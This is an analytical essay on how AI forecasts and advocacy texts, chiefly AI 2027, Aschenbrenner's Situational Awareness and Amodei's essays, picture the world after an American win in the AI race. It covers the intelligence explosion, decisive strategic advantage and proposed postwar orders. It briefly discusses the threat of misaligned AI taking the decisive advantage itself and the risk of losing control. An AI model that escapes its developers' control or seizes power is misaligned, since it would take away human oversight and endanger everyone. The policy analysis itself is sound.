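# How AI scenarios depict the years after the United States wins the AI race

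## What it means to win the AI race, and which texts describe what follows

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and among their companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea published by Transformer in spring 2026, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Most writing on the race is about how to win it, but between 2024 and 2026 a handful of forecasters, strategists and company leaders also described the world after an American victory.

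People define winning the AI race differently. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, says it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is market share, which a country can gain and later lose. Others define winning as being the first to build AI far beyond human ability, which they believe would give the winner a lead that nobody can close. The race has a definite end only under this second definition. According to Transformer, this view gained ground in Washington during the Biden years, when officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do) was near, would arrive suddenly and would bring lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

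As of December 2026, American officials still talk about winning the AI race, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". The best Chinese models trail the strongest public American ones by some months. It is doubtful that China is pursuing the same goal, since its main blueprint for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and as of spring 2026 Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

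The argument that a lead of only months matters depends on several linked claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

### From automated research to superintelligence

The path to superintelligence starts with automating the work of AI researchers, who read papers, think of experiments, code them and interpret the results, all on a computer. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that AI therefore needs no robots and no mastery of biology to take over this job. It can then work on its own successors. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means a period in which AI does most AI research and so speeds up its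 own improvement. The end result would be superintelligence, which *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, quantifies how much AI speeds up AI research. Its research progress multiplier is how many times faster the research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its old pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

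A high multiplier also cannot last. If the cost of training a given model halves every year, a jump in the multiplier to 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into physical limits and diminishing returns after five to ten years, the AIs would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

This arithmetic is what turns a small lead into a large one. In the August 2027 of *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, against 25 for the American one, which itself stood at 10 in June. Those two months therefore contain somewhere between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the distance is growing. (It would shrink again if the leader reached the limits first and had to wait there, which is one reason why timing matters so much in what follows.)

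Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion from the historical trend in algorithmic efficiency, which has improved by roughly half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a decade brings five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which is about the size of the scale-up from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects the chips of the late 2020s to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, about a million times the research effort of a leading laboratory, and he assumes that this makes research only ten times faster. A decade of progress would then take a year.

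The gap between a million and ten is Aschenbrenner's allowance for bottlenecks. Experiments need computing power, and the automated researchers would have no more of it than the human ones had. Aschenbrenner replies that they would waste less of it. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also reports an awkward question from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Kokotajlo and colleagues are, if anything, more cautious about how much extra labour speeds up research. In their scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, sped up thirtyfold, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster.

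All of these are guesses about a situation nobody has observed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says the resulting acceleration is much less understood. That seems right, because it is now easier to believe that AI will do the research than to know whether it will speed research up by a factor of 3 or 50. If the factor is 3, a lead of a few months would stay that size.

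### From superintelligence to a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The lead required depends on the period, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take far more than the power to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

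In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do weapons research and achieve a century of military development in under a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough after a fast intelligence explosion.

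Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner's argument also requires that the leader could disarm a nuclear power before it retaliated. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is the most speculative part of his argument, though not absurd. Without it, the weaker side could still deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

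Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts more generally that strength leads to domination. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and it failed all three times to install the political order it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have still repelled every attempt at contact, at least by outsiders unwilling to do something monstrous. Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values by morally acceptable means, and a less scrupulous victor would face an easier task. Still, Iraq is an example of both military dominance and political failure. An army that can destroy another in 100 hours may be no use for governing the country afterwards, which is most of what a lasting world order requires.

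The winner also faces pressure to use its advantage quickly. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, compares superintelligence to a brief nuclear monopoly. A country that has the bomb and knows its rival will have it next year can attack now or let its advantage lapse. The rival can surrender or gamble on sabotage. After 1945 the United States let its monopoly lapse, against the wishes of the mathematician John von Neumann, and the Cold War followed. Alexander adds that superintelligence might offer a milder way to use the lead, such as bloodless regime change.

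Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this line of thought the dominance doctrine. In their account, it ends with the winner shutting down every other AI programme, by threat or by war, and making its lead permanent. They write that the doctrine differs from the expectation of human extinction in assuming that the builders of a superintelligence can keep it under control. That control depends largely on alignment, which means that an AI system has the goals its developers intended. In *AI 2027* the company writes down the goals it wants and trains its models on them, but it cannot check whether the training worked. If the training failed, no country has won the race, because the AI holds the decisive advantage.

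### Kinds of dominance

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to build several different international orders. Unipolarity means that one state or coalition has no military equal. Hegemony is leadership of the international order through consent and institutions as well as force. The United States had both in the 1990s. No other military came close to its own, and many states joined its alliances and trade bodies voluntarily. A country could easily have the military position without the willing followers, and it would then have to enforce by threat everything that it now gets by agreement.

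A singleton, in Bostrom's term, is something stronger, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a write-up of remarks he had published in 2002, he gives this agency two powers: it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The United States in the 1990s was far from being a singleton, since it could not have stopped every future challenger from growing. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight.

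Bostrom sees the main attraction of a singleton as an end to arms races and other coordination failures. The danger is that its mistakes would have no outside check. Today a badly run state may fall behind its competitors or lose people to emigration, and its citizens can see that others live better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might be "perpetually stable".

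Writers on the AI race rarely distinguish between these terms. Mateusz, for example, uses "beneficial US hegemony thesis" for the claim that it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though nothing in that claim concerns consent. It therefore helps to check whether an author describing an American victory means that others follow, that they cannot fight back, or that they can never again become rivals.

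### Texts that go past the finish line

Most advocates of racing don't describe what happens after the race is won. Mateusz finds that their recommendations mostly stop at reaching powerful AI before rivals do. Late in 2024, a congressional commission on China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but set no goal beyond acquiring it. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who argue this way, "then what?" Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through superintelligence.

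The relevant texts are therefore the few from 2024 to 2026 that give concrete details about the period after an American lead has become decisive, such as who holds power, what the losers get or who enforces the rules. They belong to three genres, and a criticism that is fair to one may not apply to another at all.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it should be judged by how likely each step is. Kokotajlo and colleagues aim for predictive accuracy and say they are not recommending anything. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The dates matter less here, because if a certain order follows from winning, it follows in 2030 too. The year 2027 was their single most likely guess, and their medians were later. In an update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.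 Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the "race" ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so that ending has the weaker claim to be a prediction.

*Situational Awareness* is advocacy, and so are the essays of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain the lead and set terms for everyone else. The better questions about such plans are whether they would work if governments followed them and what drawbacks the alternatives would have. Showing that governments will probably do something different does not refute an advocate. The writers' interests are also relevant. Amodei runs one of the competing companies, and shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge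 fund, reportedly of more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

Research institutes have published comparisons of several possible outcomes, including American dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, compares four scenarios. It rates a US national project as a high risk for war, for loss of control over AI and for a bad order that becomes permanent, and as a low risk for misuse by terrorists and similar actors. Such comparisons don't predict which outcome will happen, so they can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, but they can be biased. Barnett and Scher openly favour an international halt, and they concede that they may have misrepresented other people's plans while filling in details that the originals left vague.

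Some scenarios also recommend policy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and security outlet, that his team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is meant to present policy recommendations. The story form is meant to test them, since many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how to carry them out. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the team was recommending a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China instead of a race.

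### A permanent order or a passage

Across all three genres, the authors differ most over what American dominance is for. Some want it to last. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope that democracies can turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", at best an "eternal 1991". Others see a lead as a means to other goals. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in international negotiations. Aschenbrenner is somewhere in between. He would "cash in" part of the lead for safety work, but he also wants a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules and enforcement that stop other actors from building superintelligence or comparable weapons. American power would back this regime, and he gives no date for that backing to end.

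An author who treats American dominance as temporary must explain what comes next and why the strongest state in history would allow it. An author who treats it as permanent relies on stabilizing assumptions, the conditions that must hold for it to last: no rival catches up in secret, other states tolerate their position, the AIs keep obeying, and the people who command them keep behaving well. A forecast that covers only the victory doesn't require these assumptions.

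## Situational Awareness and its coalition of democracies

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) devotes only a few of its 165 pages to the world after an American victory, in the chapters *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*. In them, the US government takes charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 and brings in democratic allies. The coalition gets far enough ahead of China to slow down for safety when it has to. Once China can see that it has lost, the United States offers to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, provided that China doesn't build its own. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the series a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley conversations that relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

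### The Project

The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for a US government-led effort to build superintelligence. It need not involve nationalisation, and he compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the companies would "voluntarily" merge their work into it (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the key officials. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

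Aschenbrenner expects this because of how governments have behaved in earlier emergencies. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, it set up a committee and gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner thinks the response to AI will also be late and clumsy, and then enormous. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or proof that China has infiltrated the leading laboratories.

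He also thinks no company could do the job. Keeping Chinese intelligence out would take vetting, surveillance of staff and physical protection that only a government can provide. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Rival companies would also find it hard to slow down together. After the dangerous period, the government would keep the military uses and companies would develop the civilian ones, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

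### From the Gulf War to a healthy lead

The Gulf War suits Aschenbrenner's argument about military dominance because numbers cannot explain the coalition's one-sided victory. An attacker normally needs three to five times the defender's strength against entrenched troops, and the coalition barely matched Iraq in soldiers, tanks and artillery. Its advantages were guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. (His figure of 100 hours for the ground war leaves out more than five weeks of bombing beforehand, although the bombing relied on the same technology.)

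If superintelligence packs a century of military progress into a decade, as Situational Awareness suggests, each year of lead is worth about ten years of technology. A two-year lead would therefore match the low end of the US-led coalition's 20-to-30-year advantage in the Gulf War, while a two-month lead would be worth less than two years of technology. So the Gulf War doesn't support the paper's claim that a lead of months might be decisive. That claim depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months, the leader might be able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

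The leader must also turn better designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, with the economy growing by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, a two-year head start makes an economy about 1.7 times as large as it would otherwise be. That is a big advantage, but much smaller than the Gulf War coalition's economic advantage over Iraq.

Aschenbrenner calls a lead of about two years "healthy", mainly because it gives the leader time to work on safety. The leader could pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A two-month lead would allow neither. He imagines officials whose safety tests gave ambiguous results and who want to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. He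 isn't confident that a government would decide well in that situation, but he is confident that competing startups would do worse.

A long lead also gives rivals time to attack. *Situational Awareness* says in a footnote that everyone behind will have a "big incentive" to disable the leader's computing clusters during the limited time before its lead becomes permanent. Later critics named this problem the Manhattan Trap, in which rivals have more reason to stop anyone from winning the more decisive the winner's advantage would be.

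### The offer to everyone else

Aschenbrenner's deal with China is meant to avoid that danger. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in other countries' affairs, promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them, and share the peaceful benefits. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States would offer the deal to avoid a last-ditch attack on its data centres, and China would accept because it knew it could not win.

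His two chapters differ on when to make the offer to adversaries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, it comes only once the United States is clearly going to win. In *The Project*, he hopes a similar offer will reduce other countries' incentives to race, which it can only do if they hear it early. To accept an early offer, China would have to abandon a race it might still win, while a late offer can't prevent the race and comes when China has the most reason to consider sabotage.

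Noninterference would also have to be limited, since the United States could hardly check that a country was not building superintelligence without inspecting or spying on its data centres. The deal would leave the Chinese Communist Party in power, and Aschenbrenner warns that AI could make a dictatorship permanent by providing tireless surveillance and perfectly obedient police. He doesn't explain how the coalition would share the benefits of superintelligence without sharing those tools.

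*Situational Awareness* models its alliance of democracies on the Quebec Agreement. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, never to use it against each other, and to use it against others only if both consented. The agreement worked during the war. British scientists went to Los Alamos, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. But in 1946 Congress, which didn't know about the agreement, passed the McMahon Act and cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

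Aschenbrenner wants allies partly as a check on how the United States uses superintelligence. In the case he cites, that check lasted five years. The allies he proposes would be valuable at first because Britain is home to Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea are part of the chip supply chain, and other democracies would add industrial capacity. But they would have much less to bargain with if a superintelligence learned to make chips and run factories.

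For everyone else, Aschenbrenner invokes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to the United Nations for sharing civilian nuclear technology. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 and inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work", and it has worked fairly well. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But the sharing also did some harm, as India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

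The bigger difficulty is that the treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. Those five included the Soviet Union and China, so the treaty never required a rival great power to go without the bomb. The closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union would not renounce the bomb while the Americans still had it, and it tested its own in August 1949. Aschenbrenner's offer to China is less generous than the one Stalin refused, because the United States would keep its superintelligence.

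### What has to hold

This order will last only if the secrets stay secret, the lead is long enough, rivals take the offer, and American checks and balances survive. The AI must also obey, which Aschenbrenner calls an unsolved but solvable problem. His case that these conditions will hold is much stronger for some than for others.

He argues hardest for secrecy, which has its own chapter. Researchers would work in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with extreme vetting and less freedom to leave. He shows that a leak would be disastrous, but not that these measures would prevent one. The Manhattan Project had strict security too, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect a national effort, judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American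 laboratory already. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories were under much tighter security. Two years later, the White House was still telling agencies to develop voluntary security partnerships with companies.

Situational Awareness explains well why a two-year lead would be better than a two-month one. It is less clear that the United States can have a two-year lead, and much of the paper's evidence suggests it can't. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It could make AI chips with only two or three times worse performance per dollar than Nvidia's, and it could steal the algorithms. The paper argues that American research could still be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, if nobody steals it. The best Chinese models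 are now months behind the best American ones, so the actual gap looks closer to two months than to two years.

Situational Awareness offers little support for its claim that rivals would accept the offer. It argues only that they will know they can't win and so will have no other option. This is hard to reconcile with its case against treaties. It calls an international agreement on AI safety "fanciful" because any party could secretly start a crash programme and gain a decisive lead. The arms control of the 1980s was stable, it says, because each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating. A country could gain far more by cheating on an agreement to have none, or on one made while technology is changing fast.

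The postwar regime proposed in *Situational Awareness* is also an agreement under which most countries have no superintelligence, so it too is vulnerable to cheating. It avoids this problem only if the United States is far enough ahead to catch a country that cheats and stop it in time. In that case, American power keeps the peace, and China's promise to abide by the agreement adds little. No other country could by then enforce the American promise of noninterference.

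Aschenbrenner has historical support for the fourth condition, that American checks and balances hold. The constitution, the courts and the habit of generals refusing illegal orders have long restrained the world's strongest army, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". But he also says that a dictator with robot soldiers need not fear a coup, and an American president with robot soldiers would have no generals or troops who might refuse orders. His preferred comparison, command over nuclear weapons, is only partly reassuring because, as Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit that power. Aschenbrenner admits that almost no one has worked out how the Project's checks would function. He expects the temptation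 to crush opposition to be "terrible", and hopes that the wisdom of the American founders will prevail.

### A self-fulfilling forecast

Within weeks, critics in the AI safety movement objected that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the rivalry it describes. They drew on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority calls it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. For example, a country might consider bombing a foreign launch site after a missile killed five of its people, but nobody would expect it to bomb a power station across the border whose air pollution killed ten of its people a year. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in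 the ozone layer. He found that efforts to deal with such threats tended to fail when great powers put national survival first. By one count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times.

The critics argue that a government that thinks this way can race even without a rival. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American officials in the Cold War feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. If the critics are right, the United States might not use a healthy lead to pause, because a government that had spent trillions in the belief that the nation's survival was at stake would have to relax enough to stop for six months.

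The text partly supports the objection. Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about the Project is "not normative, but descriptive". In the same chapter, though, he calls the Project the only sane option and says that the government should start early. He also says that the Chinese effort would begin "if and when" Beijing woke up to AGI. He expects advances in AI to wake it, but doesn't consider whether a trillion-dollar American crash programme, which would be hard to hide, might do so sooner.

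Counting words is weak evidence, though. A whole chapter of the series is about controlling superhuman AI, a danger to everyone, and Aschenbrenner does give a reason for rejecting treaties, mostly in a footnote. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits the essay with bringing the idea of a superintelligence project into the mainstream, but people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, and American fears of losing the AI race date from 2017. Talk of cooperation also continued after the essay. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. So the objection is right that the essay is advocacy and that it neglects how China would react to the Project. It is less convincing about the essay's effects, because by late 2026 the United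 States had adopted little of the plan, even though it used much of the essay's language.

### What the US government had done by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs through the end of 2028. So far, the US government has become a major customer of the AI companies and has begun to test their models, but it hasn't merged the companies or taken charge of their research.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The goal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but the means are quite different. Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models from several vendors, and criticised earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. The policy therefore includes competition between suppliers, which Aschenbrenner's Project would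 end. Agencies are also to plan high-security computing facilities and help "willing" companies vet staff and protect data centres.

The government has gained influence over model releases mostly by informal means. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 the White House, without specific legal authority, asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release.

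On 2 June, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities, and companies can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

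The government's relations with the AI companies also make a "voluntary" merger hard to picture. By spring 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. But the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had called its chief executive "an ideological lunatic", as Transformer reported.

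The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the body whose name comes closest to the Project. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its other members are Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States leads in AI, but Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). It is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), which suggests it is much more like an advisory committee than a secret weapons programme.

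The industry has not needed Congress to pay for the build-up. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single private data-centre venture. Public ownership is still only being debated in opinion pieces. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against it, and in late October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still calling for it.

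Aschenbrenner predicted a government project "in some form". If heavy involvement by the security agencies counts, he is on course to be right. But the rest of his plan, including the offer to China, needs a stronger version, in which one organisation holds the secrets, pools the computing power and can decide to slow down. At present the president would be promising to share the benefits of systems that private companies own, and would have no licensing power to make them keep the bargain.

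## Dario Amodei's entente and the hope of a durable democratic lead

Amodei thinks democracies can win without a government takeover of AI. In his plan, private companies keep building AI, while a coalition of democracies keeps the necessary chips away from China and then uses its lead to win over the rest of the world. He calls this the entente, a name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. He described the plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do, and called it his "current guess" at the best approach.

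The plan assumes what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Powerful AI would be less capable than superintelligence, but he expects it to be enough to upset the balance of power.

### A bargain backed by force

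The coalition begins by securing its own chip supply, quickly training ever larger models, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Its better AI then gives it military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share of AI's benefits for every country that supports the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they too are better off giving up the competition, because they would receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

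The carrot, a share of AI's benefits, could be large. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 per cent a year, which would make an economy six times as large after a decade. Poor countries would have good reason to join the coalition for that, but China would have much less, because it has its own AI industry and could develop many of the same things a few years later. The carrot therefore works best on countries that were never going to threaten the coalition, which would have to rely almost entirely on the stick to influence China.

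It is also unclear what the coalition would withhold. Amodei writes that rich countries have a moral duty not to leave the developing world out. In a footnote to a later essay, he adds that everyone, including China, should enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. But if the coalition gives its cancer drugs to everyone, it can't also offer them as a reward. It could share the drugs and keep the AI that designed them, but then China would be giving up its military ambitions in return for things Amodei thinks it should have anyway.

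### From a temporary lead to a durable one

Amodei's most hopeful outcome is an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had triumphed for good looked most plausible. The coalition's lead would have to last, and in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei explained how it might.

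DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just nearly matched the best American models at lower cost, which raised the question of whether American limits on chip sales were pointless. Amodei argued that they mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, while DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He wrote that smugglers might be able to hide a $1 billion trade but probably couldn't hide a $100 billion one.

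Amodei didn't think clever engineering would make up for having fewer chips either. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality to about a quarter each year, but companies then spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model. Once a new method spreads, the company with the most chips can gain the most from it.

If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects an unstable bipolar world. With equally good AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and it has a large industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

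Amodei put this very tentatively, writing that it was "unclear" whether the unipolar world would last, that there was "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage, and that the democracies "might" take a long-lasting lead. The reasoning comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Once AI does the research, the country with the better AI also improves it faster, so its lead grows.

Amodei's own footnotes give reasons to doubt that a democratic lead would last. In 2024 he expected AI's help in building better AI to matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He sounded less sceptical in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the dangers of AI. By then AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). Amodei thought AI might be one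 or two years from building its successor by itself. He warned of a "runaway advantage", mainly as a reason to stop a dictatorship from gaining one first.

In a footnote to the 2026 essay, however, Amodei concedes that denying China chips can delay it by no more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own. The lead will be durable only if automated research makes it self-sustaining before then. Amodei also says that China would pull ahead if both sides had equal AI. If he is right, the coalition's AI must stay far enough ahead to outweigh China's manufacturing advantage for as long as the order is to last.

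### Inside the autocracies

Amodei wants the coalition to help bring about democracy everywhere, whereas Aschenbrenner's similar offer to rivals includes a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In the 2024 essay, democracies use their superior AI to counter autocracies' propaganda, and perhaps to provide information and AI services that dictators lack the skill to block or monitor. Dissidents might each carry a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people.

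His evidence that this would work is thin. Better living standards have promoted democracy in the past, he says, "to at least some extent". Education and mental health are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders, and he expects AI to improve both. Repressive governments also depend on citizens not knowing how many others share their discontent, so uncensored communication should weaken them. But Amodei also gives counterexamples. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China, and it didn't. The internet seemed to help protesters during the Arab Spring, but may turn out to help dictators more. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy by itself, and expects it to do so only where democracies control the best AI.

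Timing is a problem because Amodei expects the change to be gradual and the struggle "long and protracted", while the chip advantage lasts a few years. AI could also strengthen dictatorships in the meantime. Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of automated surveillance and policing, and thinks such repression may be the default outcome in China. A lead of a few years would delay China's getting these tools but not prevent it.

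By 2026, Amodei favored a more forceful approach. He wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and a dominant coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He would treat some uses of AI, including large-scale surveillance, as crimes against humanity in certain cases. He also suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable as a form of government.

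China's leaders would probably not accept the 2024 bargain on these terms, because the coalition would be asking them to stop competing in return for peace and prosperity while it helped their citizens remove them from power. Leaders who believed Amodei's forecast would regard the offer as gradual surrender. The coalition could perhaps impose the bargain anyway, but then the order would rest on force, at least for China.

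### The danger from the winners

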